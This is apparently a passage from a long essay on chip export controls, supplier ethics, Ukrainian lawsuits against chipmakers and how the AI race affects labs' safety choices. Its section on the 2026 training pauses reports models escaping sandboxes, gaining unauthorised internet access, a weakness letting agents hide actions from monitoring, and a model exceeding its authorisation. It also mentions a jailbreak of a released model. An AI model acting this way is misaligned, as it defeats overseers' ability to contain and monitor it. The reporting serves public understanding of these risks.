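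These employees were replaceable, since Cadence could have sent another technician. But the sales depended on colleagues keeping information from the export compliance staff. In 2019, for example, an employee told a colleague to recall an internal email and resend it without a reference to the PLA. One honest message to the compliance office might have ended the business years earlier, so speaking up could have prevented much more than resigning would have. Speaking up would also have been risky for an employee in China, whose colleagues earned commission on the sales.

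All four tests rest on the assumption that a better Chinese missile is harmful. An engineer at CARDC presumably sees it as national defence, much as an American engineer sees the F-35 fighter, for which TSMC also makes chips. A Taiwanese engineer has a more personal reason to object, because China could one day aim the missiles at Taiwan.

### Chips in Russian weapons

In December 2025, Ukrainian civilians injured in Russian attacks, and relatives of civilians killed in them, filed five suits in Dallas against Texas Instruments, AMD, Intel and the distributor Mouser. The suits concern ordinary components of the kind investigators have long found in Russian weapons, not AI accelerators.

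The plaintiffs say government agencies, forensic investigators and journalists had repeatedly warned the companies that their parts were reaching Russia and Iran. They accuse the companies of "willful ignorance" and of failing to screen distributors (Curriden, 2025, *Lawsuits*). They also argue that Texas law forbids entrusting something dangerous to a known violent actor. One of their lawyers, Mikal Watts, later claimed that the federal government had told Texas Instruments, Intel and AMD that their practices did not follow export law, but he declined to describe the evidence (Curriden, 2026, *TI, Intel, AMD and Mouser Successfully Move Ukrainian Lawsuits to Federal Court*).

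The companies answer that they sold lawful products and did not send them to Russia. Intel says it suspended shipments to Russia and Belarus after the war began. At a hearing in May 2026, a lawyer for Texas Instruments said the plaintiffs had to show that the chips in the missiles came from these manufacturers and "got there through misconduct" (Curriden, 2026, *Tech Companies Make Their Case for Dismissing Ukrainian Tort Lawsuits*). Intel's lawyer argued that federal export law leaves no room for a state claim. According to RBC-Ukraine, the defence also says Russia bought many components lawfully before the 2022 sanctions. The plaintiffs compare the case to the opioid crisis, in which they say suppliers ignored warning signs about who ended up with their products.

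On 1 July Judge Sidney Fitzwater rejected the argument about federal law, but he dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had not shown that the companies' conduct was necessary for the harm to occur (Curriden, 2026, *Judge*). He let them try again (Brewer, 2026, *Ukrainian Civilian Suit Against Semiconductor Cos. Dismissed*), and in August the companies asked him to dismiss the revised claims too. At a hearing on 6 November, the latest reported step, he seemed reluctant to accept that the manufacturers had a duty to keep their parts out of Russian missiles. *Judge Doubts Ukrainians Can Tie Semiconductors To Strikes* (Brewer, 2026) reports that he asked what duty exists under Texas law.

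The judge's causation test is close to the replaceability test, and it has the weakness that Glover's bandits illustrate. If each missile contains parts from dozens of manufacturers, and Russia could replace any one of them, then no manufacturer's conduct made the difference. That may be a sensible limit on damages, but it doesn't settle what the companies owed morally. By the end of 2022, any large chipmaker could foresee that its parts would keep turning up in Russian weapons. The contribution was still remote, and no company could stop every reseller. These companies probably owed a serious effort to trace and cut off the distributors whose goods kept appearing in the weapons. A trial would examine whether they made that effort, but there has not been one.

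Other suits face different obstacles. In August 2026 Ukrainian civilians sued Ubiquiti, an American maker of networking equipment, in New York. They argue that its radio links became part of the network Russian forces use to coordinate drone attacks, according to Legal 500's *Corporate Human Rights Liability In U.S. Courts Over Russia's Drone War* (2026). With this argument they don't have to match one chip to one missile, but the company's contribution is less direct. Legal 500 compares the case with an earlier one over bulldozers that the Israeli army used to demolish homes. An American appeals court refused to decide that case because American military aid had paid for the bulldozers. Victims may therefore find it hardest to sue over sales that the American government financed.

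In June 2026, in a case about surveillance systems that Cisco allegedly built for China, the Supreme Court further narrowed two federal routes for victims to sue. Batt (2026), who works for an advocacy group, writes in *Supreme Court Decimates Key Remedies for Tech Complicity in Human Rights Abuse* that the decision "all but eliminated" them for technology companies. For now, regulators, customers and employees are more likely than victims to hold companies accountable for such sales.

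### Professional codes and the UN principles

Members of the IEEE, the main professional body for electrical engineers, promise to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" and to disclose dangers promptly. The IEEE's code of ethics does not mention weapons or armed forces, or specify which country's public it covers, so an engineer who works on a missile guidance chip could claim to protect the public in one country while endangering people in another.

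The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the equivalent body for computing, addresses the problem more directly in its 2018 code. Members must avoid harm, and if a system is meant to cause harm, they must ensure that the harm is ethically justified. This leaves room for some weapons. But the ACM doesn't explain how to judge whether harm is justified, so engineers in Beijing and California could both sincerely believe that their work meets the requirement. Neither body has much power to enforce its code, because an engineer who loses her membership can still design chips.

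The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are more useful to a supplier. They aren't legally binding, but they call on companies to respect human rights even where national law requires less. Under the Principles, a company that causes or contributes to an abuse should stop and help to put it right. If the abuse is linked to the company's products only through a business relationship, the company should use whatever influence it has, and consider ending the relationship if that fails.

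A chipmaker whose parts pass through several resellers to a Russian drone would normally fall under the last of these. John Ruggie, who drafted the Principles, later explained that a company can go from being linked to an abuse to contributing to it if it knows about the problem and does too little. His standard fits the Texas claims better than the judge's causation test does, because it depends on what the companies did after the warnings.

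Under the Principles, a company should check whether its own country's army abuses people's rights, just as it would with a foreign customer. In 2022 the UN's working group on the subject added that arms companies cannot substitute a government export licence for their own checks. The Principles do not require companies to arm a democracy. The main worry behind the chip controls is strengthening a rival, but the Principles do not forbid that if the rival's army is not abusing anyone's rights.

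### Three positions on military customers

Some people argue that suppliers should provide chips to their own state and deny them to its rival. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Alex Karp, the head of the defence software company Palantir, and Nicholas Zamiska argue that Silicon Valley's engineers are obliged to help defend the country that made their success possible. Their best argument is that engineers in a democracy can refuse military work fairly safely, while those in an authoritarian state often can't, so widespread refusal would weaken only the democracies.

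The view that engineers and suppliers should equip their own side depends on trusting one's own government, including future governments that will have the same chips. Jeff McMahan argues in *Killing in War* (2009) that people who fight for an unjust cause do wrong even if they obey the rules of war, and something similar seems true of those who equip them. A rule of supplying one's own side would also require a Chinese engineer to help the People's Liberation Army. Supporters such as Amodei avoid this implication by making democracy the criterion instead of nationality, but they must then say what to do when a democracy asks for something they think is wrong.

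Anthropic faced that problem in 2026. It was willing to supply the Pentagon but did not want its AI used to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or to make targeting and firing decisions for lethal weapons. The Pentagon replied that a private company should not dictate how the armed forces use technology, according to InternetUA. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally (Carter, 2026, *Rita Lin Blocks Pentagon's Anthropic Lawsuit Against The Department Of Defense*). The ruling concerns how the government may treat a supplier that sets conditions, but does not settle which conditions a supplier should set.

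Li's remark about policemen suggests another position, that companies should sell to all civilian buyers and leave security to the government. The best argument for it is that voters can remove an elected government, but they did not choose the boards of Nvidia or TSMC to run foreign policy. Elected governments have intelligence services and can weigh a hospital's needs against a military risk. A company that refuses every customer in a country because of its government also harms many people who have nothing to do with the army.

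This is a good argument only when the company knows no more than the government does, and Cadence knew more. It is also weaker for companies that lobby over the rules. Nvidia has spent years trying to persuade Washington to allow more sales to China, so it shares some responsibility for the resulting rules.

Pacifists and some other critics of the arms industry would refuse military work for any side. After the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener refused to share a wartime paper with an engineer working on guided missiles, and published his reasons in 1947. He thought scientists were responsible for the foreseeable uses of their ideas. People who refuse all military work don't have to decide which side's weapons are justified. If enough people in every country refused, they could also slow an arms race that neither side wants.

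Not all engineers will refuse military work, and a country whose engineers refuse may depend for its safety on others who accept it. Refusing also works much better for engineers asked to write a guidance program than for those asked to design a chip. A chip designer can turn down every military contract and still find the chip in a military server, because resellers can sell it to the military. An engineer who wants no part in any war would have to stop working on general-purpose chips, which is a lot to ask when the contribution to war is so remote.

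### Employees who refused

The best-known protests took place at cloud and software companies, where staff can more easily find out who the customer is. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's work on the Pentagon's Project Maven, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to design AI for weapons. But the Pentagon continued Maven with other companies, including Palantir, and Google dropped its promise in February 2025.

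In 2019, more than a hundred Microsoft employees objected to a $479 million contract to supply the US Army with augmented-reality headsets. Microsoft kept the contract, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company would not withhold technology from "institutions that we have elected in democracies". After years of technical trouble with the headsets, Microsoft handed the programme to the arms company Anduril.

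Protests over Israel's use of American cloud services had mixed results. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide these services to the Israeli government. The contract continued. Microsoft also fired several protesters in 2025, but that September it cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The company said its own review had found evidence supporting parts of the report.

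Employees had demanded a much wider break with the Israeli military, but the newspaper's evidence probably influenced Microsoft more than their protests did. The Guardian's sources also said that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon. If it did, the surveillance continued without Microsoft. Williams would still consider ending its own part a good reason for Microsoft to refuse, but by the replaceability formula the refusal would have achieved little beyond delay.

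## How does the chip race affect AI developers' decisions to speed up or slow down?

Some people in AI laboratories make a version of the argument that somebody else would supply the army anyway. A company can delay a model it thinks may be dangerous, but if a rival then releases an equally dangerous one, the company has lost its lead without making anyone safer. Chips affect this decision because they help determine which rivals can catch up, and how soon.

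### The race model

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple mathematical model of this worry. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

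A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. The team doesn't care who succeeds if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e). Overtaking pays only when s is greater than Δ ÷ e, so the leader can afford precautions up to

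s = Δ ÷ e

and complete safety if Δ is at least as large as e. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. Doubling the lead reduces it to 60 per cent, and so does halving the enmity.

Extra teams raise the risk, because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average risk is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. Knowing capabilities also raises the risk. If neither of two teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, the risk falls to 50 per cent, because neither can see that a small cut in safety would put it in front.

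None of these percentages is a forecast. The teams in the model choose once, cannot make agreements and get no warning before the disaster.

### Does a chip lead buy time or cost it?

Supporters of chip controls want to increase the lead (Δ). Amodei argues that a clear American lead would give the leader room to be careful. Critics answer that the controls and the accompanying military language increase enmity (e) on both sides. In the model, if a policy doubles both the lead and the enmity, safety doesn't change. Nobody has measured enmity, so the model can't show which effect is larger.

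Enmity could even exceed 1, meaning that a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Armstrong and colleagues leave this case out. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who compare such thinking about AI to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who thought this way might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. The paper adds that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

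A second difficulty seems to me more serious for the argument that a chip lead gives developers more time. In the model, Δ is the gap between the top two teams. An American laboratory's closest rival is usually another American laboratory, which can buy the same Nvidia chips, so keeping chips from China does not change that gap. It may give the United States a lead of several months, but no single company can safely use that lead to slow down unless its American competitors slow down too.

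*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories in roughly this position, competing for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. They go from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they get there in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe along the way. A common rule on how much compute goes into research would extend this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 per cent. If one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

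The 75 per cent figure is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan uses it as an illustration. Gan also sets the strength of the competition to make the model reproduce an assumed racing speed, so the finding that competition explains most of that speed is partly a result of that choice. The result about restraint by one laboratory is more useful because it depends mainly on the assumption that rivals still want the prize.

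Other models reach different conclusions about whether the danger would slow anyone down. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a disaster hurts both rivals whoever causes it, so the harm cancels out when each compares going first with going second. Both therefore race, however terrible the disaster would be. This result assumes that the disaster is about equally likely whoever goes first. A country that believes it is more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could instead lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

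### What the laboratories have said

Anthropic has backed chip controls more firmly than any other large AI company. When it stopped serving Chinese-owned companies in September 2025, it said that they could be required to share data with Chinese intelligence services and could use its models to train their own. Amodei later said the ban cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars in revenue. Giving up that revenue is decent evidence that the company is sincere, although the ban also makes it harder for competitors to copy its models.

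Anthropic has used the same rivalry to argue for building faster at home. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), the company supported the effort to "maintain and strengthen America's dominance" and warned that an energy shortage could force American developers overseas. In 2023, Amodei told Congress that a pause in American development would hand power to adversaries.

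In its submission the same month, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It said that state AI laws could undermine national security, and offered a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Two months later it launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme that helps friendly governments build data centres on their own soil. OpenAI argued that these countries would otherwise rely on AI from authoritarian states. The programme also brings OpenAI more compute and more customers, so the company has a commercial reason for it as well as the stated one.

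President Trump, the most important supporter of that case, may no longer support it. On 20 November 2026 he said that his administration would not allow American companies to build data centres overseas, according to *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (Global Times, 2026). Global Times is a Chinese state-run paper, and a press conference remark is not a rule. If he meant it literally, such a ban would rule out much of what OpenAI proposed.

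The clearest link between a lead and a laboratory's own safety rules comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the document in which it sets out what precautions it will take as its models improve. From 2023 the company had promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Semafor reported in February 2026 that a new version dropped this promise, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is very close to the formula of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a team with no lead can afford no precautions. (Anthropic did keep other precautions.)

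Anthropic's policy is good evidence that competition affects what a laboratory is willing to promise. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the chip race, because the competitor need not be Chinese. It also doesn't show that Anthropic has ever trained a model it would have delayed without competition.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped training twice in the summer of 2026, so competition does leave some room for restraint. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August the company paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety, after an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox (the closed environment in which a company tests a model). According to Axios, the main pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI did not start its largest planned training run until 28 August.

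In September another research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report, describes how the company set teams of AI agents to break out of their own restricted environments, fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

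Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

These decisions are evidence against the simplest account of the race, in which no developer dares to stop. But the pauses were short. The second began after an incident on 20 September, so together they lasted less than four weeks. That is about an eighth of American models' lead over Chinese ones, which the Institute for Progress puts at six and a half months. OpenAI could stop for that long without letting China catch up. It ran a bigger risk of falling behind its American competitors, and shelving a finished model probably set it back more than either pause.

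OpenAI said it stopped for security reasons. It also had legal and commercial reasons, since by October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them might sue or stop being a customer. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted. Either way, the harm fell partly on OpenAI itself, whereas the race models mostly concern a disaster that everyone shares. A company may well stop over a break-in it has to answer for and still race towards a shared disaster.

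In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei went beyond pauses after accidents and proposed placing independent evaluators inside the laboratories, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating with other countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

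Evaluators can find a danger, but this slows development only if someone acts on their findings. Measures that would slow development directly need rivals to join, and an agreement between competitors to slow down might also break antitrust law. In the essay, as in its February policy, Anthropic declined to slow down alone. That position is reasonable under Gan's model, but it is also convenient for Anthropic.

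### Brakes and dialogue

The American government could impose a common pace, but President Trump has so far refused. In late September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". A few days later Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan argues that it won't slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much from going faster. In the model, even requiring every laboratory to devote 25 per cent of its compute to safety, up from 5 per cent, reduces the risk only from 75 to 54 per cent.

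Trump has been more willing to talk to China. At a summit in Washington in September, he and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The two governments also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said beforehand that the talks aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and let each side warn the other of serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

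The latest result came from Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that no major military operation "should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xi's own statement was more general. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), he wanted the two sides to guard against the risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. In 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would extend that principle to all major military operations, if China interprets the new agreement the same way.

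Neither account mentions a limit on training or compute. Bessent said that the agreement would not affect the competition, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins SI wins." Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and two Chinese ministries objected. The talks may reduce the risk of a misunderstanding, but so far they give neither country a reason to slow down. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

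Chips could in principle supply such a reason. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and only certified countries could import the best chips. Within a country, a company would have to accept oversight before accumulating enough chips for a frontier training run. Countries with a lead in chips would then be using it to get everyone to accept the same rules rather than to stay ahead.

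The plan works only if buyers want the chips badly enough to accept inspection. In 2026 Beijing turned away most of the H200s that Washington was willing to sell it, so offering those chips would probably not have persuaded it to accept inspection. Newer chips might, but the offer becomes less attractive each year that Huawei improves. Belfield expects the institutions to take years or decades to build.

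### Licences for models

In June 2026 the United States applied export controls to AI models themselves. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with safeguards against hacking. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that a researcher at Amazon found a way round those safeguards, known as a jailbreak, and that Amazon's chief executive told officials about it. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

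Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. It called the order disproportionate. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the company as saying that the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

Press accounts differ on the government's reason for the restrictions. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for them. Reuters reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (The Straits Times, 2026) that he cited a risk of the models being diverted to military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Both had seen the letter and were probably describing the same passage, because one of the regulations the letter relies on applies only where such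 a risk exists. A letter can invoke that regulation without giving evidence of the risk. The administration's dispute with Anthropic earlier in the year over military uses of its models may have made officials quicker to act, but nobody has shown that it caused the order.

The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5, including American organisations that defend critical infrastructure. OpenAI gave a new model a limited release the same day (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both of Anthropic's models (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

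Foreign customers use Mythos by sending questions to servers that Anthropic controls, without receiving a copy of the model. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), a legal analysis, calls it novel to treat that access as an export. Doing so seems inconsistent with BIS's earlier advice that selling the use of chips over a network was outside its rules.

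Controls on hosted models are also easier to enforce than controls on chips, because a company can switch off a model within hours, while American officials have no easy way to stop a chip once it is in Malaysia. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning, and recommend that such countries negotiate guarantees of access and keep open models they can run themselves in reserve. The best open models are now mostly Chinese, so frequent cutoffs could send allied customers to the suppliers that Washington wants to hold back.

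The episode shows that a national-security argument can slow an AI lab down as well as speed it up. Here it slowed the release of finished models, but Anthropic could still train its next one.

### *Mutually Assured Deregulation*

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, disputes the idea that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He calls this idea the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it depends on three premises: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow developers down enough to matter, and that arriving first makes a country safer on balance.

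He has the most evidence against the first. On Arena, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 in a year, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China.

These figures exaggerate the convergence. Besides the problem with Arena percentages, two strong models will always score about the same on a test that is too easy for both. Harder tests show a larger gap. In the joint British and American assessment, Kimi K3 had to write working attacks on 41 known flaws in a browser component. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models averaged about 20 out of 41. Still, Abiri is right that leads so far have lasted months rather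 than decades.

On the second premise, he argues that clear rules can help an industry, and cites the car makers that did well under environmental standards. That analogy is loose, and his own account of China offers a better example. In 2023 Beijing dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance, apparently to help its companies compete, but it kept security assessments and compulsory algorithm filings. Chinese laboratories stayed close to the frontier under those rules. The American order of June 2026, by contrast, took two models away from every user overnight. How much a rule slows a company seems to depend mostly on how well officials design it.

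On the third premise, Abiri argues that unregulated speed makes cyberattacks and biological weapons easier for everyone and eventually leads to AI that nobody can control. He cites an opposing view from Janet Egan, Paul Scharre and Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, who consider breakthroughs in the United States critical to American technological superiority.

A supporter of chip controls can accept most of Abiri's argument and still want the lead. Even a few months' head start helps cyber defenders, and the limited release of Mythos 5 gave some of them a powerful model first. A country that gains its lead by denying chips to a rival also doesn't have to give up any safety rules to get it. It can adopt a rule that delays its developers and still stay ahead, as long as the delay is shorter than the lead.

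I think this is the best answer to Abiri, but it supports only those who want both the controls and the rules, not a government that cites the race as a reason to reject both a slowdown and binding limits. It also depends on somebody using the time. In 2026 the clearest examples of that were OpenAI's two pauses, which came after its models had got out.
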